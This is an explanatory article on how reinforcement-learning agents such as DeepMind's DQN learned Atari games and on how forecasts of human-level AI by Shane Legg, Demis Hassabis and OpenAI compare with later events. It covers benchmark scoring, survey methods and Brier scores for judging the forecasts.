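# From game-playing machines to human-level AI: the forecasts and how they have fared

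## What does it mean for a machine to learn general skills from games?

In the 2010s researchers built programs that learned to play Atari video games, Go and StarCraft largely by practice, and one program beat a Go champion with 18 world titles. Some of the people involved took this as a sign that human-level AI, a loose term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work, was on its way. Forecasts of its arrival have ranged from a few years to many decades. Judging those forecasts requires knowing what the programs learned and what their builders meant by "general", which they used in more than one sense.

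### Reinforcement learning in one game

The main method behind these programs is reinforcement learning: training by trial and error, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console of 1977, makes a simple example. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Every brick the ball knocks out earns points. Researchers call the program that plays the agent, and its training runs in a loop:

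1. An emulator, software that imitates the old console, sends the agent the current screen, a grid of 210 by 160 coloured pixels.
2. The agent picks a joystick action. The console accepts 18 of them (nine stick positions, with or without the button), though some games need only four.
3. The emulator runs the game forward and returns a new screen, plus a reward equal to the change in score. In Breakout the reward is zero until the ball hits a brick.
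4. The agent revises its estimates of which actions pay off, and the loop starts again.

Nobody tells an agent learning Breakout that there is a ball, or that the joystick moves the paddle. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, point out that human beginners pick up the game quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall. The agent has to learn this from pixels and points, and the points often come late. A brick breaks well after the paddle movement that earned the reward, and in some games the delay runs to thousands of steps.

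### The deep Q-network

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, produced the system that made this approach famous. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it in a preprint, and it became known as the deep Q-network, or DQN. The "Q" is a quantity that the network estimates:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi \,\right]$$

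Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible from then on. π is a way of playing. The discount γ, which DeepMind set at 0.99, makes later rewards count for less, so a point scored a hundred decisions from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored now.

The network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is the last four screens, shrunk and turned to grey. It needs more than one screen because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. It outputs an estimate of Q for each available action. The agent plays by taking the action with the highest estimate, but to learn it must also try actions that look bad, so DeepMind had it act entirely at random at first and then cut the share of random moves to 10% over the first million frames.

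In the table-tennis game Pong, the trained system estimates the value of every action at about 0.7 while the ball is far away. When the ball is close and the paddle needs to go up, the estimate for "up" stays high, but the estimate for "down" drops to −0.9 because going down would now lose the point.

Training moves each estimate towards a target based on slightly more information. Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. The agent moves left and breaks a brick, earning a reward of 1, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the program changes the weights a little to raise the old estimate. Over millions of steps, these updates spread the value of a reward back to the moves that led to it.

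Earlier attempts to do this with neural networks tended to become unstable. One cause is that consecutive screens are nearly identical. Another is that the agent's current behavior determines what it experiences next, so if moving left looks best for a while, most of the training data come from the left side of the screen. DeepMind's main remedy was experience replay. The program stores each step (screen, action, reward, next screen) in a memory that holds the latest million frames, and trains on small random batches from that memory rather than on the most recent steps. This also lets it use each experience many times. The 2015 version added a second copy of the network to compute the training targets. This copy is updated only occasionally, so the targets don't shift every time the estimates do. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched experience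 replay off.

In the 2013 preprint, DQN played seven games. It did better than all earlier learning methods on six and better than an expert human player on three. In Breakout it averaged 168 points, against 31 for the human and 1.2 for random play. But in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player has to collect swimmers and surface before the air runs out, DQN averaged 1,705 against the human's 28,010. The researchers attributed such failures to the need for strategies that extend over long periods.

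The version that reached the wider public appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games. It outscored the best existing learning methods on 43 of them. On 29, it got more than 75% of a professional human games tester's score, which was the paper's threshold for "human-level". A year later, co-author David Silver wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that DQN had reached human level in almost half of 50 games, presumably using the tester's full score as the threshold.

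### One algorithm or one player

People often confuse two meanings of "It learned to play 49 games." One is that a single learning algorithm learned each game separately, starting from scratch each time. The other is that a single trained system could play any of the 49.

DeepMind used a single algorithm, DQN, to train a separate network from scratch for each of 49 games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained for one game could not play another well.

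Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" of its kind. DQN earned that description by using the same network design, settings and training procedure for every game. It received only the pixels, the score, the number of available actions and the number of remaining lives. Earlier Atari learners relied on features that people had designed by hand, for instance by subtracting the background or treating each screen colour as a separate type of object.

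The researchers chose those settings by testing them on five of the games, then kept them fixed for the other 44. In the 2013 version, the agent acted on every fourth frame in every game except Space Invaders, where the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible on that schedule, so the team used every third frame instead. By 2015 the team had changed how the program combined neighbouring frames, which dealt with flicker in general and let the agent act on every fourth frame in all the games.

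So the method was general in the sense that engineers had to redo little for each new game. Transfer means using what was learned on one task to do another better or learn it faster. Training 49 separate networks does not test for it, so the results don't show whether learning Breakout helps with Pong. By 2016, according to Silver, DeepMind could also train one network on several Atari games. Playing a game that the network never trained on requires even more general skill. The same distinctions apply to later systems such as Agent57 and AlphaStar.

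### What a score of 100% means

Atari scores are not comparable across games, since a good result is 30 points in Breakout and tens of thousands in Seaquest. Researchers therefore rescale them into a human-normalised score:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On this scale, random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%. In the game Alien, random play scores 227.8, the tester 6,875.4 and DQN 3,069.3. DQN beats random play by 2,841.5 points, which is 42.7% of the tester's margin of 6,647.6. The table's raw scores come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) and its percentages from *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

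| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 6,875.4 | 3,069.3 | 42.7% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 1,496.4 | 3,358.6 | 246.2% |
| Asteroids | 719.1 | 13,156.7 | 1,629.3 | 7.3% |

Over the whole set of games, DQN's scores ranged from 2,539% on Video Pinball to 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-range planning. An average across games can therefore be above human level even when the agent fails completely at several of them.

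The formula's 100% mark is the average score of DeepMind's tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes, with the sound off and no pausing or saving. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, doubted that this score represents strong play, because a casual search found higher scores online for a few of the games, though those players may have had more time.

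A score expressed as a percentage of human performance depends heavily on the human baseline. An earlier study used a complete beginner, who averaged 156 points in Seaquest, while the expert in the 2013 preprint scored 28,010. For 30-minute games, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists human scores of 47,388.7 in Asteroids, more than three times the 2015 figure, and 742 in Assault, about half the 2015 figure. Using 742 in the formula would raise DQN's Assault result from 246% to roughly 604% without any change in its play. This does not correct the 2015 result, because the two tables are based on different playing times.

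Practice time is the other thing the percentage leaves out. Papers usually state it in frames, and the console shows 60 frames a second:

200,000,000 frames ÷ 60 per second ≈ 3,333,333 seconds ≈ 926 hours

That is about 38.6 days of non-stop play, the amount DQN had for each game. The *Nature* paper gives the figure as 50 million frames because it counts only the frames on which the agent acted, one in four. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended counting the skipped frames too. DQN's 926 hours were about 460 times the tester's two hours.

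### Why researchers chose games

Atari games became a standard test through free software that connects learning programs to an Atari emulator. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted tasks varied enough to support a claim of generality and interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might meet in practice. They also wanted tasks made by outsiders, so that researchers could not bias the test toward their own method, even by accident. The Atari 2600 had over 500 games, written to challenge human players. The team tuned its methods on five games and tested them on 50 others, chosen at random from 123 suitable titles.

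Games are also fast to simulate. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, so 926 hours of play need little more than nine hours of emulation, not counting the network's own computing. Atari games are also repeatable. Each starts from the same state every time, and the same moves lead to the same result, so one laboratory can check another's numbers. But a program can score well in a perfectly predictable game by memorising a sequence of moves, a problem Machado and colleagues addressed with a new version of the software that adds some randomness.

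A game's score also helps a machine learn. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) observed in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that games come with a ready-made reward, often a fine-grained one, and that designers build them so that a weak player can make some progress and a strong one much more. A learning algorithm needs this kind of graded feedback to improve. Robotics and open conversation offer no reward as convenient.

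Convenience alone would not make games a test of general intelligence, and the three researchers had a further argument. They began from a disappointment. People had once expected that progress on a game as complex as chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, and it had not, because a chess program could win with search and a large database and do nothing else. Their answer was breadth. They took over a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula:

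$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment in the set E, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a simple environment counts for more than a complex one, although complex environments are far more numerous. The agent's "universal intelligence" is the sum of its expected rewards across E, weighted in this way.

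No computer can calculate this number, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Schaul and his co-authors proposed approximating it by drawing games at random from a language for describing games, giving the agent a fixed amount of time in each, letting it practise before the points count, and averaging the scores it gets afterwards. This test allows an algorithm that learns every game from scratch, which may help explain why DQN's builders found the word "general" natural. Legg was one of them, and the *Nature* paper cites his and Hutter's definition where it mentions general artificial intelligence.

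Performance in games is evidence of intelligence only if the games are a fair sample of the tasks that intelligence is used for. Schaul and colleagues granted that a game description language limited to narrow games will test only narrow skills. But they argued that one could extend the language to include, for example, three-dimensional worlds, and that even games with simple rules, such as Go, can require sophisticated play.

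Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a newer version of the argument in *AI GameStore*. They propose testing machines on "all conceivable human games", meaning games that people design for people, and giving the machines no more practice than a human player gets. They argue that people invent games partly to prepare themselves for life, so the full range of games contains the skills that life requires. This is fairly persuasive as a claim about the full range, but nobody can test a machine on every such game. By their own account, the 100 games that Ying's team built cover only casual digital games, and DQN's 49 came from one console with a joystick and a single button. Success on such a sample supports a claim about similar games, but any broader claim needs separate evidence that the skill carries over.

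### Stating and scoring a forecast

A careful forecast gives probabilities along with dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers that included, among many others, a question about Atari. The question was in how many years there would be a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that it would be feasible for a machine to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

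Written conditions for deciding whether a predicted event has happened are called resolution criteria. They seldom remove all doubt. For example, "all Atari games" might mean the 57 that researchers normally use or the several hundred that exist.

The 50% date, or median forecast, is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The simplest way to combine a group's forecasts is to take the median of their 50% dates. The 2016 survey instead fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average passed 50%. It asked some people to name the years by which the event would reach given probabilities, and others to give its probability within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two wordings should logically produce the same forecasts, but people who named years tended to give earlier ones. The survey averaged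 over both wordings.

What the event is matters even more. Most AI companies and forecasting platforms speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is their usual label for human-level AI, but they do not share one definition of it. Two terms from the 2016 survey are more exact:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists once machines, working without human help, can do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than the people employed to do it.
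- **Full automation of labour** exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

The survey's two terms, HLMI and full automation, both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Both are stricter than an older definition by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked only for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Other things equal, the looser definition should produce earlier dates. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122, even though the two terms look almost interchangeable, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

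Once events have happened or failed to happen, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 80% to each of two events:

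- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time. Scoring a forecast about a date requires choosing a deadline. The stated probability is 50% at the forecaster's own median date, so the score is 0.25 whether or not the event has happened by then. The 10% date is more informative, because the score is 0.81 if the event has happened by then and 0.01 if it has not.

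## What did the builders of game-playing systems predict?

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, published a predicted date for human-level AI four years before the first DQN preprint, and he has kept to it since. In 2015 he and his two co-founders signed a much more cautious statement. Demis Hassabis, one of those co-founders, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. OpenAI, which also invested heavily in games, set goals in 2016 but gave no dates for them.

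### Legg's date of 2028

In his year-end blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" for 2025. Trying to be more precise, he still considered about 2025 the most likely year, but his mean estimate was 2028 because he gave a fair amount of probability to the 2030s. He put 90% probability on the years from 2018 to 2036.

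Legg argued first from hardware. He had plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years, and he expected them to reach 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. (They reached the first milestone in 2022, about two years late.) He concluded that computing power was unlikely to determine whether AGI was possible, so the remaining question was how to find the right algorithms.

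Here Legg took hints from neuroscience. The brain appears to learn from reward by temporal difference learning, a family of methods that includes DQN's updates. The hard part was the cortex. Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". He named deep belief networks and several other techniques of the day as candidates.

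Legg's date is older than this argument. In an October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that it went back to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He came to believe that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. That growth would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use more of both, and better algorithms would in turn make computers and data more valuable. He expected that some time in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually lead to AGI.

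That reasoning doesn't involve games, so Legg's forecast can't be an extrapolation from Atari or Go, although he later helped build the systems that made such forecasts famous.

In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman argued that putting 90% on an 18-year window requires some explanation of why other well-informed people disagree. He named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing. The few he had asked gave dates similar to his own, though he admitted that his choice of whom to ask was probably biased. That is a weak defence of such a narrow window, and the next range he gave was much wider.

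Legg gave those numbers in a 2011 interview on the blogging site LessWrong. As TIME recounts, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. His 10% date was 2018 and his 90% date was 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The year 2028, previously the mean of his forecast, was now the median, and he left a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would not arrive by 2050. Two years earlier, he had placed nearly all of the probability before 2036.

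On the last day of 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with its mode at 2025 and its mean at 2028. These two figures fix the whole curve once the starting point is settled. Counted from the end of 2011, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16:

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}} = e^{\frac{3}{2}\sigma^2} = \frac{16}{13} \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma \approx 0.37, \qquad \text{median} = 13\,e^{\sigma^2} \approx 14.9 \text{ years}$$

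Here σ measures the spread. The median falls near the end of 2026, the 10% date in early 2021 and the 90% date in early 2036. In the interview, Legg had given 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Within one year he had given two quite different spreads for what he called the same forecast. His median changed little, but he seems to have been much less settled about how late AGI might come.

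### Two forecasts about learning machines

The 2011 interviewer also asked Legg what milestone would put human-level AI within five years. Legg thought that if a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and "transfer understanding across games", then "we'll be getting close".

DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from pixels, which met the first half of that condition reasonably well. It did not meet the second half, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. By the standard Legg had set before the work began, the Atari result was no reason to expect human-level AI by 2020.

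Legg's post of December 2011 also comes closest to forecasting a general-purpose learner within a decade, meaning one learning algorithm that masters many different tasks without being redesigned for each. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", or by the end of 2019. By this he meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all of it learned rather than programmed in. The system would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

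By the end of 2019 laboratories had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but apparently nobody had combined them all in one system. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could handle images, video games and actions, came in 2022, so Legg was wrong about the date, though not by much. Some readers of the forecast count Gato as a near hit and add that a determined laboratory could probably have built something similar by 2019, but nobody tried very hard. That would defend a forecast of what was feasible, but Legg said he expected to see such a system.

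Legg was also roughly right that machine learning would fill the role he had assigned to the cortex. He told Patel that today's large language models are extremely good at predicting sequences, and that an excellent predictor needs only some further steps to become a powerful general agent. He was wrong about the techniques, since language models are not built from deep belief networks or any of the other methods he listed in 2009.

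### The same date for the same thing?

Legg gave 2028 as his date in 2009, 2011, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. A forecaster can keep the same date by lowering the standard for meeting it without saying so, so it matters whether Legg expected the same thing by 2028 each time.

In 2009 he wrote "roughly human level" and gave no test for it. In the 2011 interview he called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. When he spoke to Patel, he defined AGI as a machine that can do at least "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", and he put the chance of it by 2028 at 50%.

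In a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg used almost the same words to define what he now called "minimal AGI". He still put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can do, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

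The definition has therefore been stable since at least 2023, and only the word "minimal" is new. It is unclear whether it changed before then, since that depends on what "roughly human level" meant in 2009. If the phrase meant the abilities of an ordinary person, nothing has changed, but if it included what Einstein could do, the date has slipped to somewhere between 2031 and 2034. When Fry said that Legg had predicted AGI by 2028 for over a decade, Legg replied, "That's minimal AGI", and pointed to his blog from 2009, though the 2009 post does not make that distinction.

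"Minimal" is also less lenient than it sounds. Legg would test for it in two stages:

1. Testers assemble a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically do. The system has to match typical human performance on every one of them, and a single failure is enough to disqualify it.
2. A team then gets a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may inspect the system's inner workings. If it finds such a task, the system fails.

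Compared with the 2016 survey's HLMI, minimal AGI leaves out physical work and cost and requires only typical ability. But it allows no gaps in what it covers. In December 2025 Legg thought the best systems still had several gaps. They were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as a person does in a new job. They also had trouble reasoning about pictures. A system might fail to infer that a car looks small because it is further away, or miscount the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

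The first of these gaps dates back to at least 2023, when Legg told Patel that models lacked what psychologists call episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and still have it the next day. He thought fixing this would take a change of design. Two years later he still listed continual learning as a weakness. He has said throughout that he sees no fundamental obstacle, and he may be right, but by his own strict test this gap alone would make the forecast fail.

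### Why an unchanged 50% is a revision

Keeping the chance at 50% as the deadline approaches requires a change of mind. On the log-normal curve of December 2011, the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 is about 64%, and about 43 points of that belong to the years up to the end of 2025. Those years passed without AGI, so anyone who had learned nothing else should remove them and rescale what is left:

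$$P(\text{by end of 2028} \mid \text{not by end of 2025}) = \frac{0.64 - 0.43}{1 - 0.43} \approx 0.36$$

Legg said 50%. To get from 36% to 50%, he must have become more optimistic about the remaining three years than he was in 2011. The rise of language models is the obvious reason. He told Patel that researchers now had, for the first time, a scalable way to build models with some degree of understanding.

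He has also been careful about what a 50% forecast means. He told Patel that if 2029 comes without AGI, someone will tell him he was wrong, and he will reply, "Come on, I said 50% chance." That is fair, but it also means the 50% forecast can't do well or badly, since its Brier score is the same whatever happens. His outer dates are a better test. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, and it didn't arrive, which is mildly in his favour.

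Legg's estimate finally seems to have changed in 2026. In September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He also thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI. According to Inc. Russia, he then raised the figure to 65% after researchers produced a run of scientific results with the help of AI in the second half of November. Outside experts had not yet checked many of those results. Inc. Russia writes only "AGI", so it's unclear whether the 65% refers to minimal AGI.

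Legg has separated his forecast of what a machine can do from the question of when people will use it. At a conference in March 2024, as reported in AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), he said that AGI might come soon but that its practical deployment was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. In December 2025 he told Fry that within a few years a job that used to need 100 software engineers might need 20. The two statements are compatible if the first was mainly about robots and the second about work done on a computer, but his emphasis has clearly shifted toward earlier effects.

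### What Legg now thinks of games

Patel said that Legg's early research described intelligence as success in many open-ended environments, which "almost sounds like a video game", and asked if he still thought this way. Legg said that his view had evolved because of a flaw in the formula he had written with Marcus Hutter.

The formula weights each environment by the length of the shortest program describing it, but that length depends on the machine that runs the program, which Legg calls the "reference machine". On one machine, a maze might take a few lines to describe and a conversation millions, while another machine could have conversation built in. The mathematics doesn't determine which machine to use, and the choice affects how much each environment counts towards an agent's intelligence.

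Legg now thinks the natural choice is one that favours the kind of world people live in. Human intelligence is known to be possible, it has changed the world profoundly, and a machine that matched it could do the cognitive work in the economy. This weakens the theoretical case for games as a test. An Atari game is as good as any other environment of equal complexity if every simple environment counts, but using the human world as the standard requires someone to show that the game is relevant to it.

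In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that startled human players. Legg told Patel that the program had rated the move as unlikely but plausible, and that its search then showed the move was very good. He argued in 2023 that language models mostly blended what people had already written, and would need this kind of search to go truly beyond it. Yet he told Fry in 2025 that AlphaGo itself was "very narrow", and gave it as an example of what the word "general" in AGI was supposed to exclude.

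### "A generation of talented researchers"

DeepMind's most direct statement during the Atari period is *General Purpose Learning Machines*, a short essay for Edge, a website that asked many thinkers in 2015 for their views on machines that think. In it, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) welcomed a "string of stunning successes" in their field and declared the "AI winter", a long period of low confidence in AI, to be over. They added that some people had gone as far as predicting that human-level AI "might be just around the corner", and replied, "It's not."

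They thought the remaining technical problems were difficult but solvable, and that solving them would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plentiful computing power and ideas from machine learning and neuroscience. They expected this timescale to disappoint the most optimistic observers but to give the field time to deal with questions of safety and ethics.

The essay has "general purpose learning machines" in its title but gives no date for them, and "a generation" is too vague to score as a forecast. If it means 20 to 30 years, the problems would be solved between 2035 and 2045. Legg had given even odds for 2028, which was only 13 years away when he signed, so either he compromised on a joint text or the three were using the phrase loosely. The essay does show that in the year DQN appeared in *Nature*, the heads of the company behind it were publicly telling people to expect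 a longer wait.

### Hassabis shortens his range

Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast considerably from "a generation", and most quickly in the past year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists his recent forecasts. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, possibly sooner. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* "I'm updating nearer and nearer" and gave a forecast of two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

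The middle of Hassabis's range moved from about mid-2033 to early 2029 in roughly ten months. The new range ends before the old one began, so anyone who took the December range to cover all reasonable dates would have been wrong about his own view within a year. He attaches no probabilities to his ranges, so it is hard to say whether events badly surprised him or he had simply left out dates he thought less likely.

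Hassabis has grown more confident partly because of AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks with many steps. But he acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That is a reason to give his dates less weight than a forecast from someone with no audience to persuade, even if they are sincere.

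Hassabis's idea of AGI is more demanding than Legg's minimal version. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said it requires consistent performance across all cognitive tasks and the ability to come up with new scientific ideas. He said existing programs could play Go like a world champion, but asked whether a system could invent Go, or could have arrived at relativity with the information Einstein had. He thought current systems were still far from this, and in the same interview put AGI "probably three to five years away". The forum post that quotes him is sceptical, partly because many such predictions have already failed.

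Both founders now mention 2028, but if Hassabis still holds to that standard, they are forecasting different events. A machine that could have discovered relativity would be close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg said in December 2025 he expected some years after 2028. By the same definition, then, Hassabis has become the more optimistic of the two. Legg told Fry that this sort of confusion is common. He often finds that people whose dates differ from his are using another definition, and sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen.

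In April 2026 Hassabis listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems. The first two resemble the gaps that Legg described to Patel in 2023. Hassabis and Legg both expect solutions within a few years, but so far that expectation rests more on the general pace of progress than on a demonstrated fix.

### OpenAI's goals of 2016

OpenAI started work in January 2016. That June, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published four technical goals for the laboratory (OpenAI, 2016). The goals had no dates, so they are plans rather than forecasts, but they show which route to general AI the laboratory thought most promising.

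The first goal was to measure progress by scoring how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but specifies that the goal is the user's. The environments would include games, robotics and language tasks, and would share one format for what the agent sees and does, so that a single agent could run in all of them.

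The other three goals were projects that would raise the score:

- **A household robot.** OpenAI wanted to take a robot that anyone could buy and teach it basic housework through learning algorithms.
- **An agent that understands language.** It would carry out a complex task described in words and ask questions if the description was ambiguous.
- **A single agent for many games.** OpenAI aimed to train one agent "capable enough to solve any game in our initial metric", and credited DeepMind's work as the inspiration.

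OpenAI wanted one trained agent that could play all the games, a step beyond DQN, which trained a separate network for each game. OpenAI expected this to require significant advances in reinforcement learning and in generative models, which learn to produce data such as images or text.

In December 2016 OpenAI followed up with Universe, a software platform that gave an agent access to over a thousand games, websites and other programs. The agent received the screen image and responded with keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would. This put the first goal's shared format into practice. OpenAI hoped that an agent with enough varied experience would begin to carry skills from one program to the next. It later abandoned Universe in favour of a library of old console games.

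Altman, by then the company's chief executive, looked back on these years in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). He picked out three results from 2017 as foundational. One came from a game: a program that played one-on-one matches of Dota 2, an online battle game, and took reinforcement learning to a new scale. Another was a language model that had learned something about the meaning of text as well as its grammar. The third was a method of training an AI with human preferences as the reward. OpenAI then scaled up all three lines of work, and Altman's account leads from there to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He mentions neither a household robot nor a single agent for all games. (He also predicts that OpenAI is "almost certain" to build superintelligence within another ten years.)

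Of the three projects, language has come furthest. It looked the least promising in 2016, when OpenAI wrote that no promising algorithms existed for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. People now use language models for all of these every day, though the models still make mistakes. Housework remains much harder. In December 2025 Legg did not expect robots to be able to do a plumber's job in the short to medium term, and thought they would take quite a while after that to compete on price.

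Agents built on language models in 2025 and 2026 achieve much of Universe's aim of one system that can use many programs. They can operate ordinary websites and programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI had planned for agents to acquire general skills by practising in many environments, with language as one kind of task among several. Instead, developers first trained models on enormous amounts of text and only then gave them a computer to use. These agents can already read the buttons on an unfamiliar website and have some idea of what a shopping basket is for, whereas an agent in Universe had to work out such things from pixels and rewards. Their success is therefore poor evidence for the original theory that practice in games and other environments would be enough to produce such a system.

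### The forecasts and where they stand

| Person or body | Year | Claim | Date implied | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Most likely 2025, mean 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 | Most likely year has passed; Legg thinks it premature to declare AGI achieved |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | 10% date has passed; the others are open |
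| Legg | 2011 | "Proto-AGI" with learned vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | Late; Gato (2022) is a partial match |
| Hassabis and colleagues | 2015 | Human-level AI not "just around the corner"; needs "a generation" of researchers | No year given; 2035–2045 if a generation is 20 to 30 years | Open; Hassabis now gives an earlier date |
| OpenAI | 2016 | Household robot for basic housework | None | Absent from Altman's 2025 list of results |
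| OpenAI | 2016 | Agent that carries out complex tasks given in words | None | Largely reached with language models |
| OpenAI | 2016 | One agent for every game in its metric | None | Absent from Altman's 2025 list of results |
| OpenAI (Universe) | 2016 | One agent for many programs through screen, keyboard and mouse | None | Abandoned; language-model agents now work this way |
| Legg | 2025 | Minimal AGI, then full AGI | 50% by 2028; full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI | Open; reportedly raised to 65% by 2028 |
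| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Replaced by a shorter range |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI in two to three years | 2028–2029 | Open |

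## How accurate were forecasts of progress on games?

It is too early to judge most of Legg's and Hassabis's dates for human-level AI. Forecasts about games had shorter deadlines, and two sets, from 2016 and 2017, also included probabilities, so they can be scored. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast a dozen results for 2017 and 2018, more than half of them about Atari and StarCraft. The 352 machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey forecast progress on 32 tasks, several of them in games. Both sets score slightly better than giving every outcome a 50% chance, but judging a few Atari results differently would remove most or all of that advantage.

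### Extending the Atari trend

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best published Atari results, using each learning algorithm's mean and median human-normalised scores across several dozen games. He extended each trend by eye, once as a straight line and once as an exponential curve. In May he tweeted that if progress was fairly predictable, the best median score would be around 190 to 250% by the end of the year.

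The median is the more informative of the two figures, because a few enormous scores hardly affect it.

In January 2017 Brundage judged his forecast about right, because two new DeepMind papers had medians near the bottom and the top of his range. But a year later he put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% if researchers could tune the settings for each game. His forecast was too high by the first figure, so its accuracy depended on which results he counted.

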